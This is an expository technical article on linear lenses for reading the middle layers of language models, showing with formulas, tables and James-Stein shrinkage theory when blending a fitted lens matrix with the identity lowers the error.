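# Shrinking linear readouts of language-model layers toward the identity

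## How a linear map reads a middle layer

A large language model processes text in a few dozen successive layers, and only the last produces words. The layers in between hold long lists of unlabelled numbers. A lens turns the numbers from a middle layer into a ranking of the vocabulary by multiplying them by a matrix and passing the result through the model's own output step. Researchers use lenses to follow a prediction as it forms and, more recently, to search for hidden behaviour. For example, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) uses them to look for backdoors in fine-tuned models.

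The matrix can be estimated from data, or it can be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. It can also be a mixture of the two. Mixing them is a form of shrinkage, an old statistical method that pulls an uncertain estimate part of the way toward a fixed value and often makes it more accurate. The theory of shrinkage might therefore explain when a mixture gives a better reading than either matrix alone, but whether it does depends on what the matrix represents.

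### The running total and the output step

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. In the largest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, that vector has 1,600 entries and passes through 48 layers. Each layer computes something from the vector (and, through a mechanism called attention, from the vectors at earlier positions) and adds the outcome to it. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step as

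new h = h + F(h)

where h is the vector and F is whatever the layer computes. This running total is the residual stream. Write y for the vector after the last layer. Then, for any middle layer,

y = h + r

where r is the sum of everything that the remaining layers add.

Normalization and unembedding turn y into a prediction. The common form of normalization, RMSNorm, divides y by the root-mean-square of its entries. The older LayerNorm first subtracts their mean. Both usually then multiply each coordinate by a learned constant. The unembedding, a matrix U with one row per token, gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities. Because of the normalization, the prediction depends on the direction of y but practically not on its length.

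The identity is the first guess because y = h + r. If the remaining layers add little, h is already close to y, and the output step should give sensible results when applied directly to h. *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023) traces the view that middle vectors successively approximate the final one to earlier work, including *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

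The architecture doesn't guarantee that this works. The blogger nostalgebraist, who introduced the idea of reading middle layers this way in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, pointed out that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and perform the same computation as GPT-2, yet produce gibberish when read in the middle. Nostalgebraist offered two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. A layer of the form x + f(x) can easily leave its input unchanged, which tends to keep the same coordinate system in use throughout the model. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are only tendencies, and they are weaker in other models. The reason to fit a map is that representations "may be rotated, shifted, or stretched from layer to layer", as the documentation of FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens* software puts it.

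### Four lenses in one formula

Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, write the linear lenses in a common form, which in the notation used here is

softmax(U norm(W h + b))

W is a square matrix and b is a fixed offset vector. In the largest GPT-2, each layer's W has 1,600 × 1,600 entries, or about 2.6 million. The lenses all use the model's own normalization and unembedding without retraining them, and differ only in how they set W and b.

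The logit lens takes W = I and b = 0:

softmax(U norm(h))

The logit lens requires no fitting. Belrose and colleagues describe it as setting r, the sum of the later layers' updates, to zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes its output as what the model would predict if computation stopped at the layer being read. The logit lens works best on layers near the output.

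The tuned lens trains both a matrix A and an offset:

softmax(U norm(A h + b))

Belrose and colleagues fit the pair separately for each layer to match the full model's next-token probabilities. They minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They include the offset because r may be far from zero on average, in which case omitting the offset would give the output step a kind of vector it never normally receives. Training starts from the identity and runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens in total.

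The regression lens aims at the final vector itself rather than the words:

softmax(U norm(R h)), where R minimises the sum of ‖R h − y‖² over a sample

Yom Din and colleagues fitted R for GPT-2 on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, taking one random position from each, so there are only 9,000 examples for the 1,600 unknowns in each row of the matrix. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) includes an offset. Given unlimited data, the best map is then Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹, and the best offset is the mean of y minus that map times the mean of h. In that paper, y is an average of the final vectors at the present and later positions, while Yom Din and colleagues use only the present position. Least squares counts errors in all directions of y equally, including directions that barely affect the ranking of words, so a map that fits y well does not necessarily give a good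 reading.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is the newest of the four. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in 2026. Its matrix is an average of derivatives:

softmax(U norm(J h)), where J is the average of ∂y′/∂h

Here y′ is the final vector at the same position as h or a later one, and the average is taken over positions and many texts. Each derivative (a Jacobian) measures how the final vector changes when the middle one changes slightly. J therefore estimates an average effect and is not fitted to match a target output. Petrowitsch and colleagues used 300 passages of at most 128 tokens, and report that Gurnee's team averaged across a thousand prompts. The samples are small because each prompt requires one backward pass through the network for every entry in the vector.

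Setting J = I gives the logit lens. In *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a re-implementation of the method matched the logit lens exactly in a test of this case.

### Blending the fitted map with the identity

Call the fitted map Ŵ ("W-hat"), whichever of the three methods produced it. The blend is

(1 − a) Ŵ + a I

with a blend weight a between 0 and 1. At a = 0 this is the fitted lens and at a = 1 it is the logit lens. Where the lens has an offset, the offset shrinks by the same factor of 1 − a. One could also keep the offset whole, but then a = 1 ends in a logit lens with an offset, a variant that Belrose and colleagues treat separately.

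A line of algebra puts the blend in a more useful form. Since a I = I − (1 − a) I,

(1 − a) Ŵ + a I = I + (1 − a)(Ŵ − I)

Blending leaves the identity part unchanged and scales down Ŵ − I, the fitted map's deviation from the identity. At a = 0.3, each entry of that deviation is 70% of its fitted value.

The deviation from the identity can be interpreted using y = h + r, where r is what the remaining layers add. In a regression lens that predicts y at the same position, R − I is exactly the map obtained by regressing r on h, so it gives the best linear guess at r. For the J-lens, the derivative of y with respect to h at the same position is I plus the derivative of r, so the deviation is again the average contribution of the later layers, plus whatever reaches later positions through attention. Few layers remain close to the output, and Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) note in *A Mathematical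 Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the Jacobian becomes increasingly aligned with the identity there. Blending the fitted map with the identity keeps only a fraction of the estimated contribution of the remaining layers.

A toy case with vectors of two entries shows the arithmetic. Let the fitted map have rows (0.5, −1) and (0.5, 2), and let h = (4, 1). The fitted map sends h to (1, 4). Its deviation from the identity has rows (−0.5, −1) and (0.5, 1), and sends h to (−3, 3). At a = 0.5 the blend adds half of that to h:

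(4, 1) + 0.5 × (−3, 3) = (2.5, 2.5)

Averaging the two matrices before multiplying by h gives the same answer. Suppose the vocabulary has three words, with unembedding rows (1, 0) for "river", (0, 1) for "money" and (0.7, 0.7) for "bank".

| Blend weight | Vector | river | money | bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 (logit lens) | (4, 1) | 4 | 1 | 3.5 |
| a = 0.5 | (2.5, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
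| a = 0 (fitted lens) | (1, 4) | 1 | 4 | 3.5 |

The table shows scores before normalization, so the blend's score for each word is a weighted average of the two lenses' scores. RMSNorm (with its learned constants set to one) would divide each row by a single positive number, which would not change the order. A blend can rank first a word that neither lens ranks first. Here the logit lens puts "river" first and the fitted lens puts "money" first, but the blend puts "bank" first for any a between 1/6 and 5/6.

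The effect of a given value of a depends on the scale of Ŵ. Multiplying the toy map by ten leaves the fitted lens's ranking unchanged, because normalization removes the factor, but it changes the blend's ranking. At a = 0.5 the blended vector becomes (7, 20.5) and "money" ranks first, as in the fitted lens.

The scale of the J-lens matrix, J, depends on the convention used to define it. Petrowitsch and colleagues observe that Gurnee's team write J as an average over later positions, while the reference code sums over them and skips the first 16 positions of each prompt. A 128-token passage then has 112 starting positions, each with an average of about 56 positions at or after it. If the written average gives every pair of positions equal weight, the two versions of J differ by a factor of about 56. They are interchangeable as lenses but produce very different matrices when blended half and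 half with the identity. Only the summed version equals I at the last layer. Ostrow and colleagues start the average one token ahead, which leaves out the effect of a position on itself, the only source of the identity in J.

### The question

For a given layer, fitted map on a sensible scale, and measure of reading quality, when does a value of *a* strictly between 0 and 1 give a better reading than both 0 and 1? If one does, is the reason statistical?

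Ŵ is estimated from a finite sample, so a different 9,000 sentences would have produced a somewhat different matrix. The identity has no such sampling error, but it leaves out everything the later layers do. A matrix between the two may have less total error than either, because moving Ŵ toward the identity adds a little systematic error (bias) but greatly reduces how much the estimate varies between samples (variance).

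A blend could also win for reasons unrelated to sampling. The tuned lens is fitted to match the model's final answer, so it may hide an unspoken intermediate step in the model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that it skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does. Mixing some of the identity back in might then help no matter how much data went into the fit. Or the two lenses may make different mistakes, so that averaging their scores cancels some of them. If the sampling explanation is right, the benefit of blending for a fixed model and layer should fade as the sample grows and Ŵ approaches W*, the best map that unlimited data would give. The other explanations don't predict this fading.

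No published study seems to have varied a directly and reported how the readings change, so most of the evidence is indirect. However, common lens code already contains the components of the blend. levmckinney's *Reorginize lenses*, an update to the tuned lens's public files, deleted a script that held an older version of the lens. That version computes h plus a trained correction that starts at zero, so the trained matrix is the deviation Ŵ − I. According to a comment in the code, this is done so that weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, pulls the map toward the identity rather than toward zero. Pettyjohn and colleagues build their lenses as the identity plus a fixed constant times a trained matrix, with the constant in the same position as 1 − a in the blend. But they set the constant before training, so the trained matrix can grow to make up for a small value, which it cannot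 do when the blend weight is chosen after the fit.

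## How shrinkage trades variance for bias

A single entry of the fitted map is enough to show how mixing in the identity can reduce the total error.

Suppose the best value for some entry on the diagonal is 1.5, and that estimates from different samples scatter around 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The identity has a 1 in that place whatever the sample. The estimate is right on average, so it has no bias, but its variance (the average squared distance from its own mean) is 0.25. The identity has no variance and a bias of −0.5. Statisticians call the expected squared error of an estimate its risk, and it always splits into two parts:

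risk = bias² + variance

Both candidates have a risk of 0.25. The value halfway between them has a bias of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so its risk is 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125, half that of either candidate.

Shrinkage reduces error because variance scales with the square of the weight on the estimate, while squared bias scales with the square of the weight on the identity. Moving the estimate 1% of the way toward the identity removes about 2% of its variance and adds only a ten-thousandth of the identity's squared bias. A small enough step toward a fixed value therefore always reduces the total error, however far that value is from the truth, and the remaining choice is how far to shrink.

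To define risk for a whole map, we need a measure of distance between matrices. A convenient one is the average squared difference between the vectors they produce. Write |M|² for the average of ‖M h‖² over new middle-layer vectors h. The risk of a map M is then the expected value of |M − W*|², where W* is the best map. For a regression lens, this is the amount by which M's squared prediction error exceeds that of W*. Mourtada (2019) calls it the excess risk in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*.

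### The best weight for an unbiased fit

Let V be the risk of the fitted map Ŵ, and let B be the squared error of the identity, |I − W*|². Suppose that Ŵ is unbiased, so that its average over many samples is W*. Its risk V is then pure variance. The error of the blend is

(1 − a) Ŵ + a I − W* = (1 − a)(Ŵ − W*) + a (I − W*)

Squaring the right-hand side gives a term in V, a term in B and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero, because Ŵ − W* averages to zero and I − W* is a constant. What remains is

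risk(a) = (1 − a)² V + a² B

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives the best weight, and putting that weight back gives the least risk:

best a = V / (V + B)

least risk = V B / (V + B)

The least risk is smaller than both V and B whenever neither is zero, so for an unbiased fit on a finite sample, some blend always has a lower squared error than either lens alone. The least risk equals (1 − best a) × V, so the best blend reduces the fitted map's risk by a proportion equal to the weight, best a. Compared with the better of the two lenses, the best blend reduces the risk by at most half, and by exactly half only when V = B.

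Other fields use the same algebra. *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (2026) proves that an experimenter who knows the biases and variances always gains by using data from one earlier experiment with any finite bias, however large. *Optimal Model Averaging* (2021) finds that the best amount of shrinkage is never exactly zero but quickly approaches zero as the target moves away from the truth or the sample grows.

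Suppose V = 0.30 and B = 0.10, so the fitted map has three times the identity's risk. The best weight on the identity is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, which gives a risk of 0.075, a quarter below the identity's. If a hundred times as much data reduces V to 0.003, B stays at 0.10 because the identity doesn't depend on the sample. The best weight then falls to 0.003/0.103, or about 0.029, and the gain over the fitted map falls from 75% to about 3%.

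| Blend weight | Risk when V = 0.30 | Risk when V = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fitted lens) | 0.300 | 0.0030 |
| 0.029 | 0.283 | 0.0029 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.0258 |
| 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.0564 |
| 1 (logit lens) | 0.100 | 0.1000 |

The right-hand column shows that a weight chosen for one sample size can do badly at another. An even blend cuts the fitted map's risk to a third in the small sample but multiplies it by almost nine in the large one. A blend has lower risk than the fitted map only when its weight is between 0 and 2V/(V + B), and this upper limit is 0.058 in the large sample.

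For a regression lens, changing the regression target gives the same blend. Least squares is linear in its target, and regressing h on itself gives the identity, so regressing the mixture (1 − a) y + a h on h gives exactly (1 − a) R + a I, where y is the final vector and R is the ordinary regression map. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, work out the risk of this kind of mixture for a model that learns partly from real outcomes and partly from the answers of a "teacher" model with a systematic error. If the teacher's answers contain no random noise, their formula for the best weight on those answers reduces to V/(V + B).

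They also checked the general formula by simulation, using a teacher that did have random noise, five inputs and samples of 27. Their formulas give a risk of about 0.31 for learning from outcomes alone and 0.40 for learning from the teacher alone. The best mixture put 42% of the weight on the teacher and had a risk of 0.20. They simulated the average risk at 31 weights, using 20,000 training samples for each, and every average agreed with the formula within its error margin.

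### What Stein found

The weight V/(V + B) cannot be computed directly, because B is the distance from the identity to W*, and W* is unknown. Statisticians discovered in the 1950s that, with enough unknowns, a good substitute for B can be calculated from the data.

Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, considered n unknown means and one noisy observation of each, with independent normal errors of variance 1. For a lens, the means would be the entries of W* and the observations the entries of Ŵ. The usual estimate of each mean is its observation, which gives a total risk of n. Stein proved that with three or more means, but not with one or two, another method has a total risk that is never higher than the usual estimate's and is lower for some values of the means. This surprised statisticians because the observations are independent and the means need not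 be related.

Stein's informal explanation starts with an origin, which can be any point fixed before seeing the data. Noise pushes the observations away from the origin, so their squared distance from it is, on average, the true squared distance plus n. When n is large, this total varies little relative to its size, and the statistician can be practically sure that the true means lie closer to the origin than the observations do. It therefore makes sense to pull the observations back toward the origin. Stein found that the best fraction of their distance to remove is about n divided by the observed squared distance.

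That fraction is the blend weight in another form, where V is n, B is the true squared distance, and the observed squared distance stands in for V + B. For a lens, sampling noise inflates the fitted map's deviation from the identity, and the size of the excess indicates how far to shrink that deviation. Stein's large-n calculation has the same two terms as the blend's risk and, as the paper points out, does not use the normal distribution.

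In 1961, James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit formula. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, write it for a general target t, which they describe as "any initial guess". For k means, with observations x and true values θ, the estimate of the i-th mean is

t_i + (1 − (k − 2)/S) (x_i − t_i), where S is the sum of (x_i − t_i)²

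The blend weight is (k − 2)/S. Efron and Morris also give an upper limit on the total risk:

k − (k − 2)² / (k − 2 + D), where D is the sum of (θ_i − t_i)²

The limit is below k for every set of true means, so a bad target never makes the total risk higher than that of the usual estimate, though it may make the improvement tiny. With 100 means, the usual estimate has a risk of 100. The James-Stein risk is 2 if the target is exactly right, at most 51.5 if D = 100, and at most 99.05 if D = 10,000. Using the ideal weight, which requires knowing D, would give risks of 0, 50 and 99.01 in these cases, so with this many means, estimating the weight from the data adds little risk.

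If V and B are known, blending helps even for a single number, as in the opening example. The requirement of three or more means applies when we must also estimate the weight from the same observations.

S can by chance be smaller than k − 2. The weight then exceeds 1, and the formula moves the estimate past the target. Efron and Morris recommend capping the weight at 1, which lowers the risk further.

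The theorem also applies to matrices because a matrix's entries can be stacked into one long vector, as *Double shrinkage priors for a normal mean matrix* (2023) explains. *Estimation under matrix quadratic loss and matrix superharmonicity* (2020) gives the resulting formula, in which k is the number of entries and S is the sum of their squares. To shrink toward the identity, one applies the formula to Ŵ − I. A map between 4,096-entry vectors is a matrix with about 16.8 million entries, well above the theorem's minimum of three. In 1972 Efron and Morris published a different rule for matrices, which *Adapting to general quadratic loss via singular value shrinkage* (2022) describes. Their rule also has a lower total risk than the unshrunk matrix, but it shrinks by different amounts in different directions, which a single blend weight cannot do.

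A fitted lens doesn't meet the theorem's conditions exactly. The entries in one row of a regression map are estimated from the same inputs, so their errors are correlated. Stein handles known correlations by weighting the errors to match them. For least squares on fixed inputs, the weighted error amounts to squared prediction error on those inputs, which is a natural measure for a regression lens. James and Stein extend their formula to normal noise of unknown variance. They also state, without proof, a version for uncorrelated errors that are not normal, but give no formula for it that they would seriously recommend. Efron (2023), in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator*, notes that the theorem depends on independence but that the estimates remain somewhat valid without it.

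The blend's risk formula holds whenever the fit is unbiased and V and B are finite. It shows that a good weight exists, whereas the James-Stein theorem, under stricter conditions, guarantees an improvement from a weight that one can calculate.

### A guarantee for the total only

James and Stein's theorem concerns the sum of the squared errors, so individual components can get worse, some of them much worse. Stein worked out an extreme case. In a version with 100 means, 99 are zero, one is 10, and the target is zero for all of them. V and B are then both 100, so the best single weight is a half, and the total risk falls from about 100 to about 50. But the estimate of the large mean is now around 5 instead of 10. Its squared error is about 25, half of the remaining total, whereas its own observation had a risk of only 1.

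The same thing happens on a smaller scale in real data. Efron and Morris used the batting averages of 18 baseball players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it. They shrank each average about four-fifths of the way toward the group's mean. Because they estimated that mean from the data, the formula needed a small change. On the transformed scale they used, shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and improved the prediction for 15 of the 18 players.

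One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was unusually good. Clemente had hit .400 by then and went on to hit .346, but the shrunken prediction was .290. In a genetic study of 6,033 genes that Efron describes, the James-Stein rule multiplies every gene's score by 0.224, so a large score of 4 becomes 0.9. A more flexible method, which learns from the same data how much to shrink scores of each size, reduces that 4 to 2.6.

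A lens could have the same problem. Suppose the later layers barely change most directions of the residual stream but heavily rewrite a few. The fitted map's deviation from the identity would then be mostly signal in those few directions and mostly noise in the rest. A single blend weight shrinks both equally, so it could lower the total error while weakening the corrections that change which word ranks first. Ridge regression and related penalties can shrink different directions by different amounts.

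The benefit of shrinkage also depends on how error is measured. Stein remarks that shrinkage may bring little or no improvement if one counts only the largest single error instead of the sum of squares. James and Stein show that a version of the result holds even when the penalty grows more slowly than the total squared error, so the result doesn't depend on penalizing huge errors heavily. Neither finding covers the measure that matters most for a lens, the ranking of words after normalization. A lower squared error in the vector plausibly gives a better ranking on average, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

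### How large the weight is for a real lens

For a regression lens, V has a known formula. Each coordinate of the final vector is a separate regression with d unknown coefficients, where d is the length of the vector. If the n inputs are independent and Gaussian, and the noise has variance σ², then

V = σ² d / (n − d − 1)

The denominator contains n − d because the regression uses up roughly one example for each unknown, and only the rest help average out the noise. The formula requires n to exceed d + 1, and V is very large when n is only slightly above that. The same formula holds for the sum over coordinates, with σ² as the total noise.

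Noise here means the part of y that no linear map can predict from h. It is not randomness in the model, which computes the same final vector every time it reads the same text. Some of it comes from nonlinear computation in the later layers, and some from information that attention brings in from other positions.

When B equals σ², the best weight simplifies to d/(n − 1). For d = 4,096, a common size, this is about 0.41 with 10,000 tokens and about 0.004 with a million. At 10,000 tokens, the best blend removes 41% of the fitted map's excess risk. Total prediction error also includes noise that no map can remove, so it falls by only 17%, from 1.69σ² for the fitted map to 1.41σ² for the blend. The identity's total is 2σ². At a million tokens, the blend reduces the fitted map's total error by about one part in 60,000.

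Whether B is close to σ² depends on the layer. The best linear guess at r, the sum of the later layers' updates, is (W* − I) h. Its average squared size is B, and the rest of r is the noise. Measured by squared size, B/σ² is therefore the ratio of the predictable part of r to the unpredictable part, and a linear map can predict half of r when B = σ². The next table gives the best weight for other predictable shares, again with d = 4,096.

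| Share of r that a linear map can predict | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.036 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.041 | 0.004 |
| 90% | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

These weights are calculated from the formula, not measured on a model. They suggest that blending should matter most where what the later layers do is hard to predict and the sample is only a few times d. Some published fits use samples that small. For Yom Din and colleagues' 9,000 examples, the best weight would be about 0.18 if B equalled the noise. The formula doesn't apply to the Jacobian lens, because its matrix is a plain average over texts. If the texts are independent, the variance of that average is inversely proportional to their number.

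Real activations are not Gaussian, but this is more likely to make V larger than smaller. Mourtada proves that when the true relation is linear, no method can guarantee a risk below σ² d/(n − d + 1), whatever the distribution of the inputs. For d = 4,096 and n = 10,000, this bound is within a tenth of a percent of the Gaussian value, so Gaussian inputs are almost the easiest case. Mourtada also shows that, under some conditions on the inputs, the worst-case risk is still about σ² d/n when the true relation is not linear and n is much larger than d. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated inputs with heavy tails (more frequent extreme values). With five inputs, the risk was 35% above the Gaussian formula for 12 examples and 7% above it for 95. For inputs with lighter tails than the Gaussian, the risk was slightly below the formula.

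### Why tokens from one text count for less

All these results are for independent examples, but tokens from the same text are not independent, because they share a subject, a style and often the same few names. Another token from a text already in the sample therefore adds less information than a token from a new text.

How much neighbouring tokens count as separate samples depends mainly on whether their errors are related. In least squares, the error in the fitted map comes from products of the entries of h with the noise. If neighbouring tokens had similar vectors but unrelated noise, these products would still largely cancel, and the tokens would count almost as much as independent ones. Unrelated noise seems unlikely in a language model, because the later layers draw on the same context at every position, so a linear map will often make similar errors at neighbouring tokens.

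Survey statisticians have a rough correction for samples that come in clusters, such as several people from each household. If each text supplies m tokens, and c is the correlation between the error products of two tokens from the same text, then n tokens are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) c)

independent ones. Suppose a million tokens come from passages of 128 tokens each, and c is 0.05, a value picked only for illustration. The million tokens are then worth about 136,000, and in the example with B = σ² the best weight rises from 0.004 to 0.03. If c were 1, every passage would count as a single example, the million tokens would be worth about 7,800, and the best weight would be 0.52.

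No one seems to have published a value of c for lens fits, so this argument rests on reasoning alone. Repetition within texts and heavy tails both raise V without changing B, so the weights in the table are more likely to be too low than too high. The calculation also favours taking a few tokens from each of many texts over taking many tokens from a few. Yom Din and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using one position per sentence.

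### When the fitted map has a bias of its own

So far W* has meant both the map that the fitting method would reach with unlimited data and the best map for reading the layer. These can differ because the method may estimate something slightly different from the best map, as the Jacobian lens does when it averages local effects, or because a training penalty may keep the method from reaching that map.

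From here on, let W* be the best map for reading, and let b be the fitted map's bias, meaning the average of Ŵ minus W*. (This b is a matrix, unrelated to the offset in the lens formulas.) V now stands for the variance of Ŵ alone. Write T for I − W*, the identity's own error, so that B = |T|². For two matrices M and N, let M·N be the average of the dot product of M h and N h. The blend's risk becomes

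risk(a) = (1 − a)² V + |(1 − a) b + a T|²

and the best weight is

best a = (V + b·(b − T)) / (V + |b − T|²)

With b = 0 this is V/(V + B) again. With unlimited data V disappears, but the weight need not:

best a = b·(b − T) / |b − T|²

With unlimited data, the fitted map is at a fixed point, W* + b, and the identity is at another, W* + T. Blending them gives a point on the line segment between the two, and the best blend is the point nearest to W*. That point is usually not at either end. It lies strictly between them when b·T is smaller than both |b|² and |T|², which is always true when the errors b and T are at right angles or point in opposite directions.

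Suppose the identity has |T|² = 0.10, as before, and the fitted map has a bias b orthogonal to T with |b|² = 0.05. With unlimited data, the best weight on the identity is one third, which reduces the risk from the fitted map's 0.05 to 0.033. If instead b = −½T, the fitted map and the identity lie on opposite sides of W*, and a weight of one third reduces the error to zero.

Here the gain comes from two systematic errors that partly offset each other, not from lower variance. The two explanations can be hard to tell apart in a single small sample. With V = 0.30, the best weight is 0.75 for the unbiased fit and 0.78 for the fit whose bias is at right angles to T. With a hundred times the data, the first weight falls to 0.029 but the second only to 0.35.

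More data cannot remove a bias of this kind. Sudjianto and Burakov prove this for a model that learns from a biased teacher, and they found the same pattern in consumers' complaints about credit cards. They trained one model on a simpler model's predictions of whether a complaint would end in a payment, and another on the actual outcomes. After 64,000 complaints, the first model's mistakes cost about as much as the simpler model's, while the second model's cost 8% less.

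A bias can also make blending harmful. Suppose b = ½T, so the fitted map is halfway between the identity and W*. With unlimited data, the formula then gives a weight of −1, which moves the map further from the identity, and any positive weight makes the reading worse. A map could have a bias like this if it starts training as the identity and stops too early, or if a penalty on large weights pulls it toward the identity. Such a map is already shrunk, so adding more of the identity helps only if the remaining variance is large enough to outweigh the bias, which in this example means a V above 0.025.

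## Why the identity, and when another target is better

The formula for the best blend holds for any fixed target matrix M, not only the identity. Let B now be the target's squared error, |M − W*|². For an unbiased fit with variance V, the best weight on M is still V/(V + B), and the best blend removes that same share of the fitted map's risk. With V = 0.10, the share is two thirds when B = 0.05 but only 9% when B = 1. The case for the identity therefore depends on how close it is to W* compared with other targets that need little data.

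### Small steps through the layers

The identity needs no data, and it is exactly right at the last layer, where h and y are the same vector. How good a target it is for earlier layers depends on how quickly W* moves away from it with distance from the last layer.

Some of the resemblance comes from the architecture alone. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a published set of lenses, compares the model's J-lens matrix before and after training. The cosine similarity between the two matrices (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) is 0.509, but it drops to 0.008 when the identity is subtracted from both. Nearly all the agreement came from the residual stream carrying vectors forward unchanged.

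Each layer's update is fairly small relative to the residual stream, especially in deep models. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, averaged the vectors in each passage and measured the ratio of each layer's update length to the stream's length. The mean ratio was 0.54 in a 12-layer model, 0.29 to 0.37 in models with 32 to 40 layers, and 0.18 in a 64-layer model. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that within Llama 3.1 70B, the relative size of the updates drops sharply around the middle and rises again only in the last few layers.

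But many small updates can add up to a large change. Suppose each update in the second half of a 64-layer model is 0.18 times as long as the stream, and all of them are at right angles to one another and to h. Their sum is then about 1.4 times as long as h.

Experiments that remove layers also suggest that the identity is a good approximation to one layer but a doubtful one to many. Belrose and colleagues replaced the layers of Pythia 6.9B with the identity one at a time, and only the loss of the first layer did much harm. Gahtan and colleagues removed several layers at once from Llama 3.1 8B, starting with those that change the stream's direction least. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 4.6 to 5.8 with two of the 32 layers removed, and to 56.1 with eight removed. A logit lens applied halfway through that model skips 16 layers.

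### Drift, and what it did to the logit lens

In 2023 Belrose and colleagues compared covariance matrices, which record how the entries of a vector vary together, across the layers of Pythia 12B. Two coordinates that have extreme values from layer 4 onward dominated the comparison. Without those two, the matrices grew steadily less alike as the number of layers between them increased, and the last layer's matrix often differed sharply from the earlier ones.

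The logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2, but it failed to give plausible predictions for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average probabilities across the vocabulary differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, two Pythia models of very different sizes differed by 0.0068 bits.

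Those models are old, but newer ones have a similar problem. *JLence*, a re-implementation of the J-lens, prompted Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In the middle layers, the logit lens ranked "Paris" between about 50,000th and 120,000th, and found the word only from around layer 22 of 28. The J-lens ranked it in the top hundred by layer 10, so some linear map could recover it much earlier.

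The identity can be a good target even when the logit lens gives a bad reading. The later layers may add a large constant vector, which an offset would fix. Or the model may not have computed the answer yet, in which case no linear map can recover it. The missing part of the answer then counts as noise, and W* may still be close to the identity.

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) found both late computation and drift in small 12-layer models. The logit lens settled on the model's final answer at layer 9.2 on average, and only at the last layer for 39% of positions. The directions that represent concepts turned by about 29° from each layer to the next.

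By a rough calculation, turns of that size could leave the identity no closer to the truth than a matrix of zeros after about five layers. If successive turns are unrelated, the average cosine between a direction and its later image shrinks by a factor of cos 29°, or 0.87, per layer, and reaches one half after about five layers. For a vector of length 1, the squared distance to its rotated copy is 2 × (1 − cosine), which is then about 1, the same as the squared distance from zero to that copy. This estimate applies only to the concept directions, and nobody has shown that the turns are unrelated.

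### Zero, and why scale matters

Shrinkage in statistics usually targets zero. For a lens without an offset, uniform shrinkage toward zero with any weight below 1 leaves every word's score unchanged, because it only shortens Ŵh and the final normalization removes differences in length. Yet it can greatly reduce the squared error. If V equals |W*|², for example, the best shrinkage toward zero halves the risk. A lower squared error therefore does not guarantee a better lens. If the lens has an offset, shrinking only the matrix does change the scores, because the offset then makes up a larger share of the vector.

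Shrinkage toward the identity does change the ranking, by an amount that depends on the lengths of Ŵh and h. If the fitted map makes vectors s times longer, the identity's influence relative to the fitted map's is

a / ((1 − a) s)

With s = 10 and a = 0.5, the identity has a tenth of the fitted map's influence. The two have equal influence when the identity's weight is 10/11, or about 0.91.

The summed and averaged versions of the J-lens differ in whether the last layer's map is the identity. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) uses the sum, while *JLence* averages over all pairs of positions. A passage of S tokens has S(S + 1)/2 such pairs, and only S of them join a position to itself, so averaging makes the last layer's map 2/(S + 1) times the identity. The project's tests confirm this value.

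For 64-token passages, the averaged matrix is 32.5 times smaller than the summed one, so a weight of 0.5 with the summed matrix gives the same readings as a weight of 0.03 with the averaged matrix. Blend weights from the two kinds of code are comparable only after a conversion that depends on passage length.

### The best multiple of the identity

A natural remedy is to shrink toward c I, where the number c puts the identity on the right scale. Least squares chooses the c that minimises the average of

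‖y − c h‖² = ‖y‖² − 2c (h·y) + c² ‖h‖²

Setting the derivative to zero, and writing E for an average over tokens, gives

c = E[h·y] / E[‖h‖²] = 1 + E[h·r] / E[‖h‖²]

The second form uses y = h + r. If the lens has an offset, one subtracts the means from h and y. The result is then tr Cov(y, h) / tr Cov(h), a scalar version of Yan and colleagues' least-squares map.

For a regression lens, this c also makes c I as close as possible to W*, because the part of y that W* leaves unexplained is uncorrelated with h. Using c I instead of the identity reduces B by (c − 1)² E[‖h‖²]. For a J-lens, one can use Ŵh in place of y. If the code makes Ŵ 32.5 times smaller, c shrinks by the same factor, so a given weight produces the same reading under either scaling convention.

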